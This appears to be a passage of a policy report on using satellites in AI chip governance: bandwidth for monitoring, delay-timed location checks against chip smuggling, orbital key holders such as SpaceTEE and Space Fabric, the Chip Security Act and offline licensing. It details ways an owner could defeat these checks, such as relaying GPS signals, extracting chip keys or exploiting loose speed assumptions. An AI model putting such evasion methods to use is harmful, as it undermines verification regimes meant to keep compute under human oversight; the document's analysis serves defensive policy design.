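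Neither kind of link is nearly fast enough for training. Karpf says that Nvidia connects each chip in a training cluster at about 7.2 terabits per second, 72 times the speed of the best laser links he describes. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) concludes that the links between satellites are too slow for large training runs in orbit, at least at first. Slow links also make satellites a poor way to join hidden data centres on the ground into one training run. If two sites exchanged a full 2 TB set of parameters at 20 Mbit/s, each exchange would take about nine days. Developers can compress the data and exchange it less often, so slow links would hinder such a run but would not necessarily prevent it.

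A slow link could even help in negotiations, because a company or government will worry that monitoring equipment might be used to steal its models. If the equipment's only outside connection were limited to 1 Mbit/s, sending the daily reports from 100,000 chips would take four minutes, while copying out the trillion-parameter model would take half a year. The owner could check the limit without trusting the software inside the equipment.

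### Which checks could use a satellite link

Short signed messages, such as lists of the chips at a site, summaries of what the chips have been doing, and renewed permissions to run, can tolerate delays of hours, as long as the old permission lasts longer than a likely outage. Half a second of delay therefore doesn't matter, and even Viasat's median speed would be enough. The verifier could also send or collect these messages by fibre, because a valid signature is equally convincing whichever route it took.

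Cameras and alarms need a response in seconds or minutes. A compressed video stream of reasonable quality uses around 5 Mbit/s, so a Starlink dish uploading at 20 Mbit/s could carry about four. A site with hundreds of cameras would have to store most of the footage and send only what the verifier asked for. If someone opened a sealed cabinet, the alarm would be a few hundred bytes, and any of the networks could deliver it within a second or so when the link was working.

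Single milliseconds matter only when timing a chip's reply to check its location, because each extra millisecond in the round trip adds about 150 km to how far away the chip could be. A relay through Starlink has a delay of at least about 20 ms, much of it from equipment and queues whose delay the verifier can't measure separately. A trusted server in the same city as the chip, connected by fibre, could get a reply in a millisecond or two.

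Copying a model is the task that most clearly needs fibre. An inspector who wanted to re-run part of a training job on trusted hardware would need the model's parameters at that stage, and usually other data that make the copy several times larger. Sending 2 TB over a 100 Mbit/s link would take 44 hours, and an inspector could fly across the world with the data on a pocket-sized drive in less time. Installing the trusted hardware at the data centre and sending out only the result would be easier still.

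Large AI data centres already have fibre, which is faster and steadier than a satellite link and less likely to slow down in the evening. A satellite link is worth adding when the verifier doesn't trust whoever controls the cable. A government can order its telecoms companies to block or delay a verifier's traffic. A dish on the roof bypasses those companies, although the building's owner could still unplug it.

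## Could satellites verify where AI chips are?

Satellites could confirm roughly where an AI chip is, but a trusted server on the ground can usually do it more cheaply and more precisely. A satellite is useful where the verifier can't put a server near the chips. With either method, the chip must hold a secret key and answer when challenged, so neither can find a chip that is switched off.

The demand for such checks comes mainly from American export controls. Smugglers often sell chips to a shell company in a permitted country, then relabel them and send them on to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to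 El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). To detect such smuggling, a regulator needs evidence of where the chips are after delivery.

### Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites, so a chip connected to one could report its coordinates. GPS, the American system, is usually accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. But GPS works badly inside data centres, and a chip's owner can easily fake the satellite signals.

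AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls. The satellites orbit about 20,200 km up, and their signals reach the ground with a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. Concrete walls can absorb most of that, and metal roofs and server racks can block the rest. The data centre's owner could run a cable from a rooftop antenna to the chips, but would then control the cable and could tamper with the signal.

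The format of civilian GPS signals is public, so anyone can generate false ones. IAPS puts the cost at as little as $200. Most spoofers have to overpower the real signal from a distance, but the owner of a data centre could unplug the antenna and connect a generator that produces the signals a receiver would pick up in Singapore.

Newer systems make forgery harder. Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, adds cryptographic codes to its broadcasts so receivers can check the data's source. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Galileo and a commercial service called Satellite Time and Location (STL) may resist spoofing better than GPS.

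STL's satellites are also much closer than GPS satellites, at about 780 km. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so if an STL satellite and a GPS satellite transmitted with equal power and similar antennas, the STL signal would be about 670 times stronger on the ground. It could then pass through an ordinary wall, though perhaps not into a metal rack.

Neither authentication nor a stronger signal stops an owner from relaying genuine signals. The owner could leave an antenna in Singapore and send what it receives over fibre to a receiver in Shenzhen. Every code would be valid. The relay would delay all the signals equally, and a receiver treats an equal delay as an error in its own clock, so the one in Shenzhen would calculate that it was in Singapore.

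A trustworthy clock beside the chip could expose the delay, and O'Gara and colleagues say a scheme may need one. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the relay would add at least 8.7 milliseconds (ms). A cheap quartz clock, with an error of 10 parts in a million or more, can drift by that much in less than 15 minutes. An atomic clock would stay accurate for far longer, but the verifier would still have to stop the owner from resetting it.

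### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification needs no clock at the chip, because the landmark does all the timing:

1. The landmark picks a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it.
3. The chip sends back the signature.
4. The landmark stops timing when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.

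The number has to be fresh so that the owner can't record an old reply and play it back, or prepare a reply before the challenge arrives. The signature shows which chip answered. If c is the speed of light, the chip's distance from the landmark must satisfy:

Distance ≤ c × (round-trip time − guaranteed minimum processing time) ÷ 2

Each millisecond of response time beyond the minimum the chip needs to sign its reply allows another 150 km of distance. For example, if the reply takes 3 ms and signing takes at least 1 ms, the chip is within 300 km of the device that sent the request.

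The verifier should subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If the verifier subtracts 1 ms but the owner finds a way to sign in 0.2 ms, the chip could be 120 km outside the calculated circle. Subtracting nothing is always safe, though it makes the circle larger.

Another solution is a cryptographic technique called distance bounding. The chip first commits to a string of secret bits. It answers the timed challenge with a very fast calculation on those bits, then signs a record of the exchange afterwards, so the slow signature doesn't affect the timing. Current AI chips would probably need new circuits to do this well.

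An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. Delay doesn't help a smuggler much because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a regulator can assume a chip is in a forbidden location if its replies are too slow to rule that out.

This protection disappears if the verifier uses typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light. Suppose the verifier assumes that signals travel at 100,000 km per second, to allow for winding routes and queues. It would then conclude from a 10 ms round trip, excluding processing time, that the chip was 500 km away. An owner with a direct private fibre could get the same reply from a chip 1,020 km away. Both O'Gara and colleagues and IAPS warn about this attack. The light-speed formula would allow a distance of up to 1,499 km, which is less precise, but a faster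 cable can't defeat it.

The check also fails if the owner can extract the chip's private key. The owner could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer every challenge promptly with a valid signature while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. More landmarks and better clocks wouldn't help. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler would have to extract each one separately, which might deter a reseller but probably not a state that wanted 10,000 chips.

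In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints, which can come from tiny manufacturing differences, instead of by stored keys. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A working system would have to distinguish millions of chips, including some whose owners were trying to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

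### How precisely could a satellite locate a chip?

A satellite could act as the landmark, sending the challenge and timing the reply itself. Suppose the satellite is 550 km directly above the chip's claimed location, and the reply takes 1 ms longer than the distance and known processing time explain. The extra millisecond might come from slow equipment, or the chip might be 150 km farther from the satellite than claimed, so the verifier has to allow for a distance of up to 700 km.

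If the ground were flat, the satellite's height and the chip's distance along the ground would form two sides of a right-angled triangle, with the range as the longest side. The chip could then be anywhere within this distance of the claimed place:

Ground radius = √(range² − height²) = √(700² − 550²) ≈ 433 km

Small errors in range cause surprisingly large errors on the ground, because moving sideways beneath a satellite hardly changes the distance to it. Even 1 km of range error, or 6.7 microseconds of round-trip delay, permits a radius of √(551² − 550²), about 33 km. (The Earth's curvature makes these radii about 4% smaller.)

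Moving a chip along the ground changes its distance to a satellite more when the satellite is lower in the sky. If the satellite is 45 degrees above the horizon, moving the chip 1.4 km along the ground, directly away from the satellite, increases the distance between them by 1 km. But a chip that moves towards the satellite can hide the move by delaying its reply, so each satellite limits movement only in the direction away from itself, and a verifier needs satellites on several sides. With three satellites at 45 degrees, spaced evenly around the site, 1 km of range error would leave the chip at most 2.8 km from its claimed position.

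The table shows the farthest a chip could be from its claimed position, using the flat-ground approximation for the satellites.

| Unexplained round-trip delay | Ground landmark at the claimed site | One satellite overhead | Three satellites at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 0.15 km | 13 km | 0.4 km |
| 6.7 microseconds | 1 km | 33 km | 2.8 km |
| 100 microseconds | 15 km | 129 km | 40 km |
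| 1 ms | 150 km | 433 km | 301 km |

For any given unexplained delay, a ground landmark at the site always gives the smallest area where the chip could be. Adding satellites helps a lot when the delay is a few microseconds, but much less when it is a millisecond.

One satellite can send challenges from several angles because it moves at about 7.6 km per second. If it passed directly over the site and sent challenges at 45 degrees on the way in, overhead, and at 45 degrees on the way out, measurements with 1 km of range error would place the chip within a strip stretching about 3 km along the satellite's path and 66 km across it. The strip is wide because all three challenges come from the same line across the sky. Challenges from a satellite on a different path would narrow it.

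A Starlink user typically has dozens of satellites in view, so a constellation that size could easily provide the angles. But Starlink satellites normally relay users' messages. To act as landmarks, they would have to generate challenges and time the replies on board, and the operator would have to agree.

### What the rooftop terminal adds

AI chips sit in racks indoors and have no satellite antennas, so the challenge would have to go from the satellite to a terminal on the roof, then through the building's network and a server to the chip. The reply would come back the same way. Each step adds delay, which the verifier may be unable to tell apart from delay caused by distance.

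The cable between the terminal and the chip can by itself make the chip's location less certain. If the cable were 500 metres of fibre, the signal would spend 4.9 microseconds in it, there and back. A verifier who didn't know about the cable would have to allow for 0.7 km of extra range. With the satellite overhead, the chip could then be anywhere within a radius of about 28 km.

An ordinary broadband terminal could add much more. If its equipment and queues left 3 ms of delay unexplained, and the only landmark was a single satellite overhead, the chip could be anywhere within about 800 km of the claimed site.

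The verifier could measure the terminal's delay in a laboratory and subtract it, but an owner could then secretly swap in a faster terminal. A terminal 3 ms faster than the one measured would let the owner hide 450 km of extra range. The verifier would therefore need a tamper-resistant terminal with a fixed minimum delay.

A better design would probably use satellites to locate a sealed terminal and confirm that nobody had moved it. The terminal would then serve as a ground landmark, sending challenges to the chips and timing their replies. If the owner left the terminal in Singapore and took the chips to Shenzhen, the replies would take at least 17 ms, far longer than from the same building. The verifier would still have to account for delay in the local network, since each unexplained millisecond would add 150 km of uncertainty to the chips' distance from the terminal, but satellite geometry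 wouldn't magnify that error.

O'Gara and colleagues also mention a simpler arrangement in which satellites relay messages between the chip and landmarks on the ground. This wouldn't need timing equipment in orbit, but the longer path and the ground station would make it less precise.

### Where would satellites improve on ground landmarks?

In many places, a ground landmark is easily good enough. Hainan, China's southern island province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 13 ms to reply to a landmark in Singapore. A chip in Singapore should be able to reply in a few milliseconds, which would rule out its being in Hainan or mainland China.

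A chip's location is harder to verify near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 0.9 ms, after subtracting processing time, to rule out a chip across the border. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that satellites could be particularly valuable near borders because they could be more accurate. But three satellites at 45 degrees could confirm that a chip is within 140 km of Hanoi only if the unexplained delay were no more than 0.4 ms. They would do better than the ground landmark only if the radio route and the terminal had much less unexplained delay than the city's cables.

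The case for satellites is stronger where the verifier can't place a landmark nearby. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has a large data centre and is roughly 900 km from the Mongolian capital, Ulaanbaatar. Suppose a landmark in Ulaanbaatar tests a chip that is claimed to be in Ulanqab, and the measurement includes 1 ms of unexplained delay. The chip could be anywhere within 1,050 km of the landmark, including places nearly 2,000 km from its claimed position. With the same unexplained delay, a satellite directly above the claimed position would show that the chip was within 433 km of it. China might accept foreign landmarks on its territory as part of a treaty, but its government could still gain access to the buildings that house them.

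An attacker trying to corrupt a landmark in orbit would probably target its software, ground stations or radio link. Jamming the link would stop the replies, but a set of chips that all stopped replying would attract attention. For ground landmarks, O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many servers and repeating the measurements, and they describe one method that still works when some landmarks are compromised. The same approach should suit a system of satellites and servers.

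### Tests, accuracy and cost

Researchers and companies have shown that existing chips can take part in this kind of check. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, cites prototypes on H100s, and Transformer also reported an H100 demonstration. AI Frontiers says that a firmware update would be enough to add the feature, so some chips already sold could get it. The prototypes are good evidence that an H100 can answer challenges from a landmark, but weaker evidence about how well the system would resist an owner trying to extract its key. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a satellite timed an AI chip's reply.

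TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes Nvidia's own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software is optional, so a smuggler could decline to install it. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country the chips were in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

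Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, two sources told Reuters. This shows that tracking large numbers of chips is practical. But Google wants its own records to be accurate, so its experience is little evidence of whether tracking would work on owners who want to deceive the tracker.

Estimates of accuracy vary with the method and the distance to the landmarks. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods. The most recent detailed study, published in September 2026, is by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found that even in the best conditions such a system could hardly locate a chip more precisely than about 20 km, as El Español reports. That is precise enough to show that a chip has left Singapore for China, but it may not distinguish between two data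 centres in the same region.

A satellite system would have difficulty locating a chip to within 20 km because it could tolerate less unexplained delay than a nearby ground landmark. A landmark beside the chip could achieve that accuracy with up to 133 microseconds of unexplained delay. Three satellites 45 degrees above the horizon could tolerate 49 microseconds, and a single satellite overhead only 2.4.

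IAPS estimated in 2024 that the ground system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 32 H100s in 2025. Even ten times that amount would be small beside the $300 million of servers in the October smuggling case. The estimate doesn't cover a satellite scheme, which would also need antennas at the data centres and paid satellite services.

The summary on CSET's *export controls* page says that timed challenges, or pings, are more cost-effective than physical inspections, and that the best system would probably combine pings with a few inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It rates delay-based checks as highly effective and not invasive, and proposes running them continuously as a first test, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

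Inspections have their own weaknesses. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro, accused of helping to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to replace equipment that had already left. Pings would have exposed the replicas, which had no working chips to sign a reply. But an inspector can find chips in storage that pings can't reach.

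Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Singapore over the internet, and every check would correctly place the chips in Singapore.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original version gave companies 180 days to introduce location verification and ordered a study of further security features. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that their products had been diverted, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

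By 11 November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that negotiators had made minimal changes. Congress still has to pass the defence bill before the Act can become law, but it has passed one every year for the last half century.

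In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act, objecting that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former particle physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Infobae, and Foster says the company never put anything in writing.

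Foster has an interest in making his bill look practical, so his account is not strong evidence on its own. But it is consistent with Nvidia's software, which customers can already use to see which country their chips are in. The association's objection is more reasonable if it is about a system that has to work on millions of chips, including those whose owners are trying to cheat.

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, partly because owners could send pings through proxy servers or disable them. A proxy can disguise a chip's internet address, but it can't return a signed reply faster than light, so it wouldn't defeat a properly designed timing check. If an owner disabled the pings, the regulator would lose track of the chip but would have a reason to investigate. Hoefer is right that a chip's location may reveal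 little about who controls it. He also warns that tracking systems could create new security weaknesses. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a back door into its chips, which Nvidia denies.

The Act doesn't appear to require satellites. CAIS Action Fund says the Act doesn't mandate any specific technology and would allow regular on-site audits, which would suit data centres with no outside connection. Infobae lists inspections, sworn statements from companies and pings as acceptable methods. A company could send its pings by satellite, but most data centres with exported chips already have an internet connection that could carry them.

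## Could hardware in orbit serve as a trusted witness or key holder?

A small satellite could store a secret signing key, or keep a record of data centres' reports, where neither of two rival states could easily get at the hardware. One company has launched two satellites for this kind of work, though not for AI rules. Such a satellite could authenticate its own records and calculations, but it couldn't verify that the reports data centres sent it were true.

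Suppose the United States and China agree that a register of declared chips is valid only if signed with a joint key. Whoever holds the key could sign a false register. The two governments could lock the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer, that signs only when both approve. But the state that controls the building could open the module or try to work out the key from its radio emissions. The better modules have sensors to detect tampering. In 2017, only 13 of 332 models on a US government list met the highest standard of physical protection.

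### SpaceTEE

*SpaceTEE* (Michalevsky, 2017) proposes putting the module in orbit. Launching a small satellite is cheap, but reaching it afterwards is very hard. Destroying the satellite with a weapon would end the service but wouldn't reveal the key. If another spacecraft approached, public tracking data would show it, and users could stop trusting the key.

This argument is slightly weaker now than in 2017. In 2020 an American servicing vehicle docked with a commercial satellite not designed for docking, and in 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed away a dead navigation satellite. Extracting a key from a chip in orbit would still be much harder than docking, and difficult to do unnoticed.

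The proposed satellite is a CubeSat, a 10-centimetre cube weighing less than 1.33 kg. Its solar panels would supply 3.8 watts on average and one security module would need 1.7 watts, so two modules could share a satellite. Michalevsky estimated that building and launching one module would cost $170,000, or $95,000 each for a pair. Ground modules with the second-highest security rating cost up to $50,000.

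Radio contact limits the satellite more than power does. A ground station in Svalbard could reach it for about 10 minutes in every 90, sending 1,200 bits per second. At that speed a typical request takes 20 seconds, so the satellite could handle about 30 requests per pass, or 480 a day. A module on the ground can sign at least 60 requests a second. Michalevsky expected better radios to allow 50 requests a second during a pass.

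His worked example is a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites' public keys so that browsers can recognise the real site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates. With the authority's key in orbit, the system would work like this:

1. After launch, the satellite generates its own key pair and broadcasts the public key. Ground stations in different places check that they all received the same one.
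2. A ground station sends a request. The satellite signs the certificate and updates a short code calculated from every request it has ever signed.
3. The satellite keeps broadcasting the latest code. The authority publishes its certificates in a public log, and anyone can recalculate the code from the log.

An attacker who took over the ground station could still get a false certificate signed. But if the attacker left the certificate out of the log, the two codes would no longer match and everyone would know. A treaty could use the same method to expose secret use of a joint key.

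Michalevsky and his co-author, Yonatan Winetraub, later founded the company Cryptosat. It launched its first satellite in May 2022 and a second, with 30 times the computing power, in January 2023, according to The Block's *Cryptosat launches second satellite with 30 times faster computation* (2023). In his February 2023 talk *Crypto-satellites*, Michalevsky said the main customers were blockchain projects. The satellites show that the hardware can be built and launched, but not that it would withstand an attack by a major state.

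### Space Fabric

In any such scheme, an identical computer on the ground could pose as the satellite. *Space Fabric* (Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom, 2026) describes a more recent design that addresses this weakness by tying a computation to one particular satellite. All three authors work for SpaceComputer, the startup developing the system.

1. Before launch, the owner registers public details of the hardware, such as serial numbers, and loads the public keys of approved ground stations. Nobody installs a secret key.
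2. In orbit, two security chips generate their own private keys, which cannot leave the chips. NXP makes one of them, with a secret but certified design. Tropic Square makes the other and publishes its design. Both must sign every statement, so a back door in one maker's chip isn't enough to forge one.
3. When the satellite passes over a ground station, the station sends it a challenge. The satellite returns the signed challenge, its public keys and an attestation, which is a signed statement of what software it is running. If everything checks out, the station signs an endorsement.
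4. Once the satellite has enough endorsements, it bundles them into a certificate that it can attach to its later results.

The number of endorsements depends on how strong an attacker the designers expect:

Endorsements needed = d + 2c + 1

Here d is the number of dishonest ground stations and c is the number of radio links an attacker can control at once. The formula counts c twice because the attacker could switch to different links partway through. With two dishonest stations and two captured links, the satellite needs seven endorsements. Rezabek and colleagues estimate that collecting them would take 6 to 11 hours in low orbit. After that, each signed statement would take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

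The endorsements don't protect against a dishonest satellite operator. The satellite could pass the station's challenge down to a computer on the ground and send back that computer's answer. From 500 km up, the detour adds as little as 3.3 milliseconds, while signing takes at least 100, so the station wouldn't notice. Rezabek and colleagues prevent this with the serial numbers registered before launch, so users have to trust the registration. This requirement in SpaceComputer's own paper contradicts its chief executive, Daniel Bar, who claims in Payload's *SpaceComputer and Spacemanic Partner on Security Demo Mission* that no part of the process needs to be trusted.

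So far the researchers have tested the design only on the ground, using a computer the size of a USB stick, with a Raspberry Pi (a cheap hobbyist computer) relaying its messages. The attestation worked end to end, but the timings for orbit are calculated. ISS Tracker's *SpaceComputer to conduct on-orbit test of secure computing infrastructure* reported plans for a test on an unnamed satellite in October 2026, but there appears to be no public report that it flew. In July SpaceComputer was still fitting and testing Tropic Square's chip, according to Rezabek (2026), *SpaceComputer integrates TROPIC01*. Metro.cz's *Brněnská Spacemanic spolupracuje na družici, která otestuje kyberbezpečnost* reports that a demonstration satellite built with the Czech company Spacemanic is due to launch in the last quarter of 2027.

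### Uses under an AI treaty

The simplest use would be time-stamping. Each day a data centre would calculate a hash, a 32-byte code that changes if anyone alters a single character, from its activity logs. It would send the hash to the satellite, which would sign it together with the time. If inspectors later asked for the logs, the data centre couldn't rewrite them without producing a hash that didn't match the signed one. The logs would stay on site, so time-stamping would reveal nothing about the company's work. Even Michalevsky's slow radio link could receive nearly 5,000 hashes a day.

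Time-stamping hardly needs a satellite, though, because the data centre could send the same 32 bytes to both governments, giving each its own proof. A satellite would mainly help if the governments disagreed about when a report arrived and had to convince other countries.

The case for orbit is stronger with a joint signing key, because the governments can't simply each keep a copy of it. Both could inspect the satellite's software before launch and confirm that it signs only when both approve. They could use the key to approve changes to the chip register or, more ambitiously, to renew expiring permissions for chips to run.

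A satellite could also make small checks on confidential evidence. For example, a chipmaker could submit an encrypted list of the chips it sold to a company, and the company could submit an encrypted list of the chips it owns. The satellite would compare them and publish only the number of mismatches. A list of 100,000 chips, with a 32-byte code for each, would take up 3.2 megabytes. Sending it would take more than two days of passes at 1,200 bits per second, or 13 seconds with a radio that sends 2 megabits per second.

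Re-running AI training in orbit to check a developer's account is far less practical. Repeating one-thousandth of a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take an H100 GPU 29 days. Google's first test satellite for AI computing, launched in October 2026, has about the computing power of a single server, and its chips can run for only about 15 minutes before needing to cool down, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*.

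### The problem of false inputs

The main objection to an orbital witness is that it can record only what the ground sends it. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and reports 8,000, the satellite will put a valid signature on the false report. A government that ran a forbidden training job on a thousand H100s could leave it out of the logs, and the satellite would still time-stamp the incomplete logs.

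The design in *Space Fabric* has a version of this problem. Its secure computer can check which key a ground station used but can't verify the station's claimed location, because everything the computer receives comes through equipment an attacker may control.

Comparing several sources makes lying harder. A false ownership list would not match the chipmaker's sales list, unless the chipmaker lied too. Chips could also sign their own activity reports, so the owner couldn't invent them. But the owner could still try to extract the chips' keys, and moving the record-keeper to orbit would not prevent that.

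A time-stamp is still useful if inspectors visit afterwards, because it commits the owner to one version of the log before the inspectors choose what to check. Suppose 5% of the entries in a log are false. An inspector who picks 60 at random, and can tell whether each is true, has a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Without the time-stamp, the owner could correct those 60 entries after learning which ones the inspector had picked. Random checks of the log won't reveal computing that the owner never logged.

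### Trust before launch

Each rival will worry that the other tampered with the satellite while it was being built. Generating keys in orbit means there is no key to steal before launch, but a builder could still hide a circuit that leaks the key later. *Space Fabric* explicitly leaves such attacks out of its security analysis. Rezabek's claim that generating keys in orbit removes the risk of supply-chain attacks before launch "entirely" is therefore too strong.

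Michalevsky suggested that users could check from the ground for hardware added to the satellite. Engineers would measure the satellite's moment of inertia, which describes how its mass is spread out, and compare it with the way the satellite spins in orbit. For a uniform 10-centimetre cube weighing 1.33 kg, adding a one-gram chip 5 cm from the axis would change the moment of inertia by about 0.1%. Michalevsky says the method needs more analysis, and it couldn't reveal altered software or a modified chip that weighs the same as the original.

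Taking satellites apart would be a stronger check. One state could build ten identical satellites and let the other choose nine to dismantle and one to launch. If the builder had tampered with only one, it would have a 10% chance of getting that one into orbit. If it had tampered with more, the inspectors would be certain to dismantle at least one of them, though they might miss a well-hidden change to a chip.

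### Faults after launch

Nobody can repair the satellite after launch. On Earth "you just open a terminal and debug it", Michalevsky told TweakTown. Radiation can flip bits in memory, which could corrupt a key or a signature. Michalevsky's design uses an error-correcting processor and checks each signature before sending it. The satellite planned in *Space Fabric* would carry spare computers and security chips.

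Software flaws are probably a bigger danger than radiation, because an attacker can exploit them by radio without going near the satellite. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in the trusted software would undermine the whole system, and haven't yet proved mathematically that the software is correct. Operators could fix a flaw if the satellite accepted updates, but then whoever approved the updates could also change the rules for using the key. Attestation would show users that the software had changed, though possibly only after the new version had misused the key.

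Some hardware can't be updated. The security chips in *Space Fabric* mainly support signatures that a powerful quantum computer could break. Replacing them would mean launching new chips or storing newer keys in less protected memory.

CubeSats in low orbit last about two to five years, so a treaty meant to last longer would need a series of them. Each satellite burns up on re-entry, along with any keys still on board. Before then, it could sign its replacement's public key, but the states would have to inspect every replacement before launch.

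### Alternatives on the ground

Two states could instead put the computer in a jointly guarded building, perhaps in a neutral country, with guards, cameras and seals from both sides. Guarding it would cost about as much as using a satellite. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so one post for each state would need ten guards, costing $1 million a year at $100,000 per guard. Rezabek and colleagues estimate that developing a CubeSat costs $500,000 to $2 million.

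A third option is to split the key so that no single device or country holds all of it. In the simplest method, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each state receives one other point on the line. Any two states can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one state alone learns nothing about it. Cryptographers have extended this idea to signatures, so that states can sign jointly without ever reassembling the key. If any k of n states can sign, then any n − k + 1 states can block a signature by refusing. For example, if signing requires three of five states, any three can block it.

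| | Key on a satellite | Key in a jointly guarded building | Key split among states |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to forge a signature | Tamper before launch, or exploit a software flaw | Get past the other side's guards and the computer's defences | Gather or steal enough shares |
| How to stop the service | Block its radio links or ground stations | Seize the building | Persuade enough states to refuse |
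| How to repair a fault | Launch a replacement | Send engineers from both sides | Each state repairs its own equipment |
| Time in contact | About 10 minutes in 90 with one ground station | Continuous | Continuous |

For most treaty purposes, splitting the key looks like the best choice. It gives each of two rivals a veto, just as a satellite programmed to require both approvals would, and neither has to trust hardware that the other built. One advantage of a satellite is that it could publish a record of everything it signs, whereas a hacker who stole enough shares of a split key could sign in secret.

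The states could also combine the two methods. They could split a key into three shares, any two of which would be enough to sign, and give one each to the United States, China and a satellite. The satellite would use its share only for routine requests that met agreed rules, so neither government could block these by refusing to sign. If the satellite failed, the two governments could still sign together. Who gets the shares and what counts as routine would be political decisions.

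## Could a satellite network stop chips from running?

A satellite network could stop only chips that need something from it to run. If a chip runs only while it holds a permission that expires, satellites could deliver the permissions, and the issuer could stop the chip by not renewing its permission. But fibre or a courier could deliver the same permissions, and the AI chips already in use don't need any.

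### Cutting off a site's satellite link

Satellite operators can disconnect individual customers. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. Losing the internet hurts scammers because they have to stay in touch with their victims, but losing a satellite link would not affect an AI data centre connected by fibre.

A site that lost its satellite link could keep training a model even if it had no other connection, because its chips exchange results over cables inside the building. The owner couldn't serve customers over the internet but could still carry the finished model out on a drive.

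A cyberattack in 2022 showed that equipment can keep running without its satellite link. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used one of Viasat's satellites. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring but kept generating electricity.

Some data centres also get precise time from navigation satellites. Those signals go to everyone in a region, so the satellite operator can't cut them off for just one building, and an on-site atomic clock could replace them.

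A government that wants to close a data centre on its own territory has simpler options, such as ordering the utility to cut the power or sending police to remove the chips. If the site is abroad and the host government won't act, a satellite network can stop the chips only if they are built to respond to its signals.

A satellite network could stop chips that are built to shut down on command, but an owner could block the command by unplugging the antenna. A reader's comment below Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) points out that in a server farm that blocks remote connections, a remote control would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely. Offline licensing relies on the second outcome. The chip stops unless it receives permission, so an owner who blocks messages only disables their own chip.

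### How offline licensing works

The scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe has three main parts: a signed licence, a meter that tracks use, and a circuit that slows or stops the chip. They would work together like this:

1. At the factory, the chipmaker stores a device number and the licence issuer's public key in the chip, in memory that nobody can rewrite.
2. The issuer prepares a licence containing the device number, a serial number and a limit on use, then signs it with a private key.
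3. The chip checks the signature, which prevents forgery. It also checks that the licence carries its own device number, so one licence can't serve two chips, and that the serial number is newer than the last, so the owner can't reuse an old licence.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. Before the limit runs out, the owner asks for another licence. If the issuer agrees, the chip loads it and continues.
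6. If no new licence arrives in time, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced speed.

Ordinary computers already do parts of this. Many check a signature on their basic software before they start, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors. Owners have fairly little reason to attack either mechanism, but a government facing a limit on its AI programme would have much more.

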